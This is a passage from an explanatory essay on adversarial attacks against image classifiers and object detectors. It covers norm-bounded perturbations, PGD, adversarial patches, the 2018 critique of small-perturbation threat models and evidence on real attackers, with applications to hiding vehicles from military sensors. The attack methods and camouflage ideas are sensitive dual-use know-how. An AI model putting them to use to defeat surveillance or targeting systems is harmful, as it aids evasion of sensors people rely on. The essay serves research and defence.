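# The critique of norm-bounded threat models and what it means for military perception systems

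## What is a norm-bounded attack, and what does a threat model specify?

A norm-bounded attack makes an image-recognition model fail by changing the picture very slightly. The attacker may alter every pixel, but the total change, as measured by a mathematical norm, must stay below a fixed limit. Most academic work on fooling such models has followed this rule since 2013. Since about 2018 critics have argued that it describes almost no real adversary. The dispute matters to armed forces because they use the same kind of model to find vehicles and people in pictures from cameras, drones and thermal sensors. An opponent who wants to hide a truck from a drone can use paint, netting or printed panels far more easily than they can alter the drone's pixels.

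### What the models put out, and what counts as fooling them

An image classifier takes in a whole picture and outputs one number per category. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual form, in which the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The category with the largest number becomes the label. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. It should return three boxes for a picture of a road with three trucks. The founding experiments in this field used classifiers, but a sensor that searches a landscape for vehicles needs a detector.

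In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses this definition, which sets no limit on the size of any change. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is made by slightly changing an image that the model handles correctly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes inputs "modified very slightly", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a similar definition. A truck under a tarpaulin with a printed pattern that fools the detector is an adversarial example only in the broad sense.

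### Measuring the size of a change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a single-channel picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Put them on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so neighbouring levels lie 1/255 apart. Write x for the original image and δ for the list of changes, one entry per number. Three norms are in common use:

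- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to eight grey levels and no pixel move further.

Researchers adopted these norms as rough measures of how different two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner used all three because earlier work had, but said that none is a perfect measure of what people see.

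### The standard attack, step by step

The attack is an optimisation problem. Given a model, an image x and its correct label y, find the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Epsilon (ε) is the limit on the norm, and the set of all images within ε of the original is called the "norm ball".

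Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers search. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. (The name is a little confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss.) With an L-infinity limit it runs like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the limit, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and +ε.
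2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel it gives the direction, brighter or darker, that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in its own bad direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Project back. Any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of the allowed range, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to 0 or 1.
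5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising. Then begin again from another random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

For example, if a pixel's original value is 120 out of 255 and ε is eight levels, the pixel may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. With steps of two levels, it moves to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there as long as the gradient points towards brighter values. With an L2 limit, only the projection differs. If δ as a whole exceeds the limit, the attacker scales it down in proportion.

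Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with the simplest case, a model that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step of size ε along the gradient's signs, which was often enough to cause a misclassification.

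PGD is stronger because it takes many steps. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. They also used PGD for a defence called adversarial training, in which the model learns from new PGD examples generated throughout training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

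### A sticker and a haze of noise

A one-channel image of 640 by 512 pixels, a common format for thermal cameras, has 327,680 pixels. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 327,680, or about 18. The attacker could instead change only 1% of the image, by covering a square of about 57 by 57 pixels with a patch that flips each pixel from black to white or from white to black.

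| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by 8/255 | 327,680 | 18 | 0.03 |
| 1% of pixels, by the full range | 3,277 | 57 | 1 |
| 1% of pixels, by half the range | 3,277 | 29 | 0.5 |

Measured in L2, the small sticker is three times as large a change as noise over the whole frame. In L-infinity it is 32 times as large, the maximum possible. Real surfaces seldom range from full black to full white, but even at half the contrast the sticker is a larger change than the noise in both norms. An L2 limit of 18 would allow a full-contrast patch of only 18 by 18 pixels, a thousandth of the picture.

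L0 reverses the ranking because the sticker changes a hundredth as many pixels as the noise. So does L1, the sum of the absolute changes, which is about 3,300 for the sticker and 10,300 for the noise. Which change counts as larger therefore depends on the norm, and Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) note in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that most of the literature has used L-infinity and L2. The usual limits under those two norms exclude the sticker, although anyone standing next to a truck could apply it. The noise shifts all 327,680 pixels by chosen amounts, which generally requires access to the camera or its data link.

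### Goals, knowledge and action space

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of any defence, because without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed.

An attacker's goal is broadly either untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where only a particular wrong answer does, such as "bus" for a tank. Against a detector, the attacker may also want an object to vanish or want the detector to report objects that are not there. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) measures both effects with one ratio, the number of boxes after the attack divided by the number before it. Zero means that every object has disappeared, and a value above 1 means that the detector is reporting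 phantom objects.

Researchers also classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge. White-box attacks are made with full knowledge of the target model, and black-box attacks without it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. PGD as described above is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient. An attacker without the gradient can send the target many test images and observe its outputs, or train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer. Transfer means that an attack built on one model succeeds against a different one, or that a digital attack still works in the physical world. Attacks do transfer between models, but not reliably. When Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fed examples made for one digit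 classifier to others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

The action space is the set of inputs or changes that the attacker can produce. The term comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which set out the main critique of small-perturbation research. A norm ball is one possible action space, and consists of all images within ε of a given original. Using it also assumes that the attacker can change the pixels directly, an assumption that Carlini and colleagues call common and often implicit. Such an attack is digital, meaning that it alters image data after the sensor has captured it. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene, and the sensor records the change.

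### Patterns that survive a change of view

PGD computes its change for one image, pixel by pixel. If someone prints the result and photographs it from another angle, the pixels no longer line up. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker raises the model's average error over many random views. At each optimisation step, a program samples new transformations, such as rotation, scale, lighting and camera noise, or a complete 3D rendering for solid objects. It applies them to the current pattern and updates the pattern using the average gradient.

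The method's best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier label it "rifle". Of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled 82 as a rifle and misclassified another 16 as something else. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 of 100 photographs labeled that way. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of views. The method prepares a pattern only for conditions similar to those the attacker simulated.

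The turtle's makers still tried to keep the change inconspicuous. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that aim. An adversarial patch is an optimised pattern confined to one region, with no limit on how much the pixels there change. Brown and colleagues used a variant of EOT and averaged over background images as well:

maximise over p: the average of log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

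A pastes patch p into image x at location l after transformation t. Because the average runs over many images, the patch does not depend on the scene, and an attacker can print it without knowing where the camera will be. In a demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch lay on the table.

A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same range of sizes, fooled the classifiers far less often. This is a size-matched control, an object of the same size without the optimised pattern, and it separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of simply putting something in the picture. The patch also fooled a phone app it had not been built for, but only when it filled a large part of the image. That condition is hard to meet on the ground. At a ground sample distance (the width of ground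 that one pixel covers) of 0.1 metres, the 57-pixel sticker from the example above would be nearly six metres across.

A patch that works on any background is one kind of universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern meant for many images. Universal perturbations slightly predate the patch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that adding one faint pattern to the whole frame makes a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that the same pattern carries over to other networks. Their pattern stayed within a small norm limit, so a perturbation can be universal without being unbounded, although a patch is usually both.

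### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack on a classifier by its success rate, the share of cases in which the attack causes the intended error. Studies differ in what they count as a case. Shirian and colleagues, for example, count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes don't inflate the score.

Detectors are harder to score because a box can be partly right. The standard test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. Suppose a truck fills a box of 40 by 20 pixels, and the detector's box is the right size but is shifted 10 pixels along the longer side. The overlap is 600 pixels and the combined area is 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6, which counts as a true positive at the common threshold of 0.5. If the shift is 15 pixels, the IoU drops to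 0.45, so the box counts as a false positive and the truck as missed.

Average precision (AP) builds on these counts. It is computed by ranking all the detector's boxes by confidence, then calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each point down the list. AP summarises the resulting curve in one number from 0 to 1, and mAP is its mean over classes. Some studies use a stricter standard for box placement. For example, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), a study of patches on people, averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

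A fall in mAP can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes two ways this happens in driving scenes. A patch may break one box into several fragments, or push a single box just below the IoU threshold, as in the 15-pixel case. The score drops in both cases, but the detector still reports something where the vehicle is, which may be all a driver or gunner needs. Success rate measures more directly whether the attacker achieved their goal, but for a vanishing attack it depends on a confidence cut-off. If a patch lowers a truck's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.6, the attack fails when the operator's display shows everything above 0.5 but succeeds when the cut-off is 0.7. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests defences for car detectors in aerial images, reports both AP and the average confidence on the real cars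 for its main results.

### Where the small-perturbation rule came from

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. NIST traces evasion attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The focus on tiny changes to the input came later, from image recognition, and grew out of a discovery about neural networks.

Szegedy and colleagues tested the common assumption that a network will give nearly identical images the same label. They searched for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and on every network they studied they found one that was hard to see. For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two grey levels. On handwritten digits, the adversarial change reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen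 times as strong still left it right about half the time. The result was surprising because the adversarial changes were so small.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the finding into a rule that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit camera discards them. In their famous example, a perturbation with ε equal to one grey level makes the network classify a panda as a "gibbon". The argument from camera precision only covers limits this small. The same paper used a limit of 0.25 for handwritten digits, for the separate reason that such images are nearly pure black and white, and the 8/255 that later became customary is eight times what that argument would justify.

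If the limit is small enough, the rule ensures that every altered image keeps the original's label, so a computer can score a defence on thousands of images without anyone having to look at them. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the 2014 paper's rule was intended as a toy problem, easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow likewise described the norm ball as a neat way to formalise a game for basic research, but wrote that it "is not the real game".

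By then the norm limit had become a measure of security. Kurakin and colleagues presented slightly modified images as a security concern in 2016. A year later Mądry and colleagues described the set of allowed changes as formalising the adversary's "manipulative power", and offered robustness within that set as a concrete guarantee. They added that finding better notions of similarity than the L-infinity ball was important future work. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. In 2020 *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a public leaderboard for the L-infinity and L2 versions, which came to hold evaluations of more than 120 models. Its default L-infinity setting is 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). In 2026 Shirian and colleagues still described a norm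 limit and a success rate as the typical way to evaluate robustness.

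## Why do critics say real attackers are not limited to small perturbations?

The critique took its best-known form in the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow. They criticised only papers that propose a defence against small changes and present it as a gain in security. They had no quarrel with older research on spam and malware filters, or with people who study small changes to learn how neural networks behave. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

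1. A defence improves security only if it stops something that a plausible attacker would do, so a threat model should come from a real system and the people who attack it.
2. Nearly all the defence papers use one threat model, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within a small norm limit.
3. People who attack real systems can usually choose or build their own input, make changes that anyone can see, or reach their goal without fooling a model at all.
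4. A model that withstands small changes can still fail against larger ones, and the training that protects it often makes it worse on ordinary images.

The critics concluded that a good score under the norm limit is weak evidence of security. They said researchers who study small changes should either model a realistic attacker or justify the work on grounds other than security. The first premise is hard to dispute, and the survey of more than fifty defence papers supports the description of the literature. The other two premises need evidence about attackers and about how defended models behave outside the limit.

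### The five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues defined five action spaces for attackers, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting point and what the result has to look like to a person.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
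| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or function | Malware, which still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

In the boxing match example, the pirate can change the video visibly without hurting the attack. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture, or even a recording of somebody's television screen. The idea of a small change hardly applies to the banned visitor, because the guards don't know the visitor's face and so have no original to compare the disguise with.

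Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, but they found no compelling example. They granted that subtlety often helps, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can still try a visible one. The norm limit therefore treats subtlety as a requirement, although attackers only prefer it and will trade it against other things.

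### Stop signs, malware and faces

Gilmer and colleagues went through the examples that papers on adversarial defences used to motivate their work. For each example, they asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

The most common example was an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. But this attacker has no reason to be subtle. They could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. The best-known physical attack on stop signs at the time used plainly visible stickers, so it was not a small perturbation either, unless size is measured by the number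 of pixels changed (the L0 norm).

In two defence papers, the assumed attacker is a malware author who takes a randomly chosen malicious program and changes only a few of the features that the detector extracts. Real malware authors can write any code that achieves their goal. The more sophisticated ones already encrypted the harmful part and randomised the routine that unpacks it.

In the face recognition example, the attacker has to pass as a particular authorised person at a checkpoint and wears glasses with a pattern that fools the software. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph that the system brings up, the glasses won't help, but a good prosthetic mask would fool both the guard and the software. Similarly, if the software misreads a subtly altered number plate, a human reviewing the photograph may still read it correctly, whereas a spray that overexposes the plate would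 defeat the reviewer too. In both cases, the attacker has reason to make a larger change because the attack must get past a person as well as the software.

These are arguments about incentives. Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and did not claim to know the systems in detail. The stop sign argument is convincing if the attacker wants a crash on one day, but weaker if they want the sign misread for months, since somebody will soon put a fallen sign back up.

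### An attack that changes nothing

In the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Any model with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist small changes. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) put its accuracy on unaltered test photographs at 87.3%, so an attacker who submits such photographs one after another should expect a mistake after about eight.

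Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often the model is attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison of three models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One defended model was a better choice than the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of its inputs came from an attacker who used norm-limited changes. The other defended model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

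Members of the public have carried out something close to a test set attack for fun. The phone app "Not Hotdog" judges whether a picture shows a hot dog. People fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and posted its mistakes on Twitter.

The attack works best for someone who can try many inputs and gains from any error. A driver who needs to hide one particular truck can choose where to park it, but cannot keep substituting other trucks until the system misses one. Goodfellow dissented from this part of the paper, arguing that how easily errors can be found and repeated matters more than how many there are.

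### Breaking a leading defence by drawing on the background

Gilmer and colleagues tested how a defence behaves outside the norm limit. They used the best one available for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which was another network by Mądry and colleagues, built for an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change anything as long as the digit stayed readable.

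In the first experiment, a program defined the foreground of each image as every pixel brighter than 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, plus every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. It left the foreground unchanged and altered the other pixels without limit, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In the second experiment, the program drew a line across the digit at a random angle, repeating this until the network gave a wrong answer. This attack used no gradients and no knowledge of the model or its training data, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

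A larger epsilon would not solve the problem. The altered images are so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. A model trained to give a single label throughout that ball would have to misclassify those other digits.

Gilmer and colleagues did not find the result surprising, since nobody had designed the network for such changes. MNIST networks are also easy to fool this way, because their training images show digits on a plain black background with no clutter. Still, the network with the best results in the field inside the norm ball misclassified every image when the changes went outside it, though any person could read the digits.

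### Perception, stealth and control of the pixels

Critics often treat three separate complaints about the norm limit as one. They say that norms are a poor measure of human perception, that attackers seldom need to go unnoticed, and that the limit gives attackers too much freedom by letting them change every pixel. The evidence for each complaint is different, and one can accept any of them without the others.

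Norms are an imperfect measure of perception because they can give a large value to a change that people don't notice and a small value to one that they do. If the truck of 40 by 20 pixels from the detector example is a white rectangle on black and moves one pixel lengthwise, nobody would notice, but 40 pixels flip between black and white, and the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, the maximum. In a photograph full of texture, nearly every pixel changes. Sharif and colleagues measured two small photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, and found that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. The second failure appears in a set of pictures by the vision researchers Wang and Bovik, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduced. The pictures all lie at the same L2 distance from one original, although some look far more different from it than others.

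Sharif and colleagues also tested whether people always see the same thing when a picture is changed by only a small amount in the norm. They asked 399 participants to name the digit or object in pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered to fool people as well, with changes of about the same size in the norm. For the digits, a team member made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. The table gives the share of correct answers.

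| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The participants who scored 3% were confident of their answers, because the edits had turned one digit into another. The photograph results are harder to apply to current practice, because the changes were large. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 on such small pictures means a typical change of 28 grey levels per value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower limits might not fool anyone. Their study refutes the assumption that a small norm means a similar picture, but it leaves open whether 8/255 is small enough to ensure similarity.

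Researchers have not agreed on a better measure than pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. Its tests with people found evidence against the norms and against several replacements, including structural similarity (SSIM), a score meant to follow perceived image quality. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also used human ratings and found evidence against the norms, but judged image-quality metrics to be a solid alternative. An example from Sharif and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that judgment. They swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, while the original with some noise added scored only 0.87.

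The complaint about perception is therefore well supported, at least as a warning against using norms as a substitute for human vision. Goodfellow replied in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the norm had never been primarily about perception.

Critics object that some attackers don't need their changes to go unnoticed. A video pirate can crop the picture if viewers don't mind, so even a perfect measure of how people perceive the cropping would not answer this objection.

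Sharif and colleagues started from the opposite assumption, that adversarial examples are dangerous because people do not recognise them as attacks. If airport staff notice that somebody is wearing a disguise, they can detain the person, and the software's mistake no longer matters. This is a fair point, but it supports a weaker requirement than the norm limit. The disguise has to be inconspicuous, but it does not have to be indistinguishable from the wearer's own face, which the staff may never have seen. Sharif and colleagues recognised the difference and suggested that researchers study inconspicuousness separately.

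Human observers do constrain some attackers. The evidence from 2018 supports the claim that this constraint rarely limits attackers to small changes to a known original, but it does not support the broader claim that attackers can ignore human observers.

Critics also say the norm-bounded model gives attackers too much control, because it assumes direct access to the pixels. Someone who paints a vehicle does not have that access. The paint covers only the vehicle, and the same paint has to work in every picture the camera takes. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) summed up and then argued against the objection that the norm-bounded threat model is both too weak, because it imposes a limit that real adversaries do not have, and too strong, because it requires complete control over the input.

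Engineers often test against an attacker stronger than any they expect. A system that passes will do at least as well in practice, but only if the tested set includes all the real attacker's options. The usual limits exclude the painter's high-contrast panel, just as they exclude the sticker. A model's accuracy against painted vehicles could therefore be higher or lower than its accuracy inside the ball. The defence may also have reduced accuracy on ordinary images to protect against changes that this attacker could never make.

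How far this complaint holds depends on the attacker's access. It is plainly right about attackers who can only alter the scene, but it fails for those who have broken into a camera's data link, since they may be able to change any pixel.

### A contest without a norm limit

Two months after the critique appeared, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to test models without any norm limit. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Models would have to label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would receive the complete model and could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break the model. To prevent models from abstaining on everything, the rules required them to label 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. The first model to go unbroken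 for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Without a norm limit, the contest also couldn't be scored automatically, so at least three people had to check each image, and the organisers capped submissions at ten a day per team. They also had to exclude cropped, partly hidden and ambiguous objects, so the contest still restricted attackers and would have excluded an image of a truck behind a hedge.

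Brown and colleagues supported their case with a count of possible images. With an L-infinity limit of 16 grey levels, a pixel can take at most about 32 of its 256 values, or one in eight. A 229 by 229 picture has 52,441 pixels (they counted one value per pixel), so the ball of allowed images around a test image holds about one in 8^52,441 of all possible pictures. Even together, the balls around all 40,152 test images hold a vanishingly small fraction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the other pictures are meaningless static. The argument depends on how many recognisable birds and bicycles lie outside the balls, which the count does not measure.

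The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that adjusted pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. The prize contest would start only after researchers had conclusively beaten these. The proposal itself described a worthless way to beat both pixel attacks: add random noise to the input and round the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. This hides the information the attacks use to search but does not correct the model's mistakes. The proposal set out rules for testing but left the size of the prize open. It reported no winning defence and gave no evidence on whether any model could survive the tests.

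The contest's rules would need changing for a sensor that searches for vehicles, because they counted a model's abstention on an attacker's image as a successful defense. If a detector reports nothing when a truck is present, the truck's driver has succeeded, unless the lack of a report prompts someone to look at the image.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The 2018 critique relied mainly on plausible scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for actual attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

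They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data. Among the 100, they counted 25 with the company name in an altered style, 23 with a blurred logo, 20 with cropping and 16 with no company name. Some pages combined several tricks. These methods don't require computing gradients, and phishers have used them for decades.

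Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook filters spam, drawing on the experience of a co-author at its parent company, Meta. Each post must pass four layers of checks, for automated behaviour, illegitimate account access, abnormal activity and finally forbidden content. The image classifiers that academics often attack are mostly in the last layer. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer stops anyone who sends a rapid series of test images. This supports the view that the standard threat model assumes attackers have too much access, since many academic attacks rely on a single model that returns a result for every query.

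Their third case was a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, and the winners used the fewest, 320. But they were two professionals who submitted their last entry on the final day of the 42-day contest. One person working alone came third with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. Query counts leave out the attacker's time and skill, which may be the larger part of the effort.

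The phishing study's conclusion is weakened by its sampling, because the researchers searched only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An optimised attack that worked well would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the study would have missed it. The researchers also admitted that they could not rule out the use of gradients even for the 100 pages they examined, because a blurred logo looks much the same whether someone guessed the blur or computed it. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

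Whether attackers optimise their attacks is a separate question from whether they keep perturbations small. An adversarial patch is large and visible, but an attacker normally computes it with gradients. A slight blur is a small change that anyone can make without gradients. Evidence that criminals do not optimise their attacks would therefore be as much a reason to doubt that they use patches as to doubt that they use faint noise. It supports the critics' advice to look at what attackers do, but it does not show that the unbounded attacks now popular in research are realistic.

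### Later restatements

By 2023, surveys routinely included the critique. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists three limitations of the field, including the assumption that changes are imperceptible and the habit of attacking isolated models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the research organisation MITRE. Some of the attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked working systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a motive to do so.

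*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which attacks a detector with a gradient-guided search, replies that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best one each time. On this view, the gradient only saves effort, so a gradient-based test can stand in for a patient attacker who guesses. The paper assumes this about attackers and does not measure it. The strategy also requires the attacker to see how well each guess worked, which Facebook's spammers mostly cannot do.

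*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the critique to systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system or send it queries, and the features it measures depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust them one by one. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients. It argues that a simple change made without any knowledge of the model is a more practical attack.

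### Where the critique overreaches

Although nobody knew of a case in 2018, Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that realistic scenarios for the standard rules might emerge and said that researchers should then study them. Some later versions of the critique omit this caveat. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* states without qualification that a real adversary is not bound to imperceptible changes.

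The caution is still warranted for several reasons. The 2018 search was only five researchers thinking through mostly commercial products. Incident databases depend on somebody noticing and reporting an attack, so successful imperceptible attacks are the least likely to appear in them. An attack on a military sensor might stay secret even if the victim noticed it. Attackers also adapt to defenses. Knocking over a stop sign works only until cars check their cameras against a map, and after that a subtler attack may be worth the effort.

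Some accounts also use the wrong evidence. The blog post *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), by Modern Descartes, compares norm-bounded research to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight, and attributes the repeated failure of defences to this narrow focus. But other researchers broke the 18 defences that Gilmer and colleagues mention with attacks that obeyed the same kind of norm limit. The inventors had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak, so these failures show how hard it is to measure robustness within a norm limit. The MNIST experiment is much better evidence that the limit itself leaves things out.

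Gilmer and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that, without certainty about the attacker's constraints, more robustness "has no clear relationship to security". In their experiment, one defence failed against changes it was not built for. That does not show that such defences never help against other attacks. Showing that would require comparing defended and undefended models across many kinds of change.

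The argument from cost also depends on who the attacker is. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it sensible to conclude that phishers would choose cheap tricks over heavy computation. But they also quoted Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not in the optimisation. A phisher needs such a tool because defenders can block a page as soon as they recognise it. An army that wants to hide a few hundred vehicles may need only a handful of patterns, and it can spend far more on each.

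## Why do researchers still use small-norm attacks, and do the resulting defences carry over?

Most defenders of the norm limit accept the critics' description of real attackers. Carlini and colleagues, who included Goodfellow and Mądry, called the norm-bounded threat model highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats. They still thought it worth studying because it is precise enough for researchers to compare and check results, and because they considered it almost certain that a model that fails against small changes will also fail against more realistic attackers. Researchers also hoped that a model trained to resist small changes would resist other kinds of change.

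The argument that small-norm attacks are precise holds up well for a vehicle detector. Whether results from small changes apply to realistic attackers depends on what the attacker can alter. In most experiments on images, defences developed against small-norm attacks have carried over poorly.

### What a precise limit makes possible

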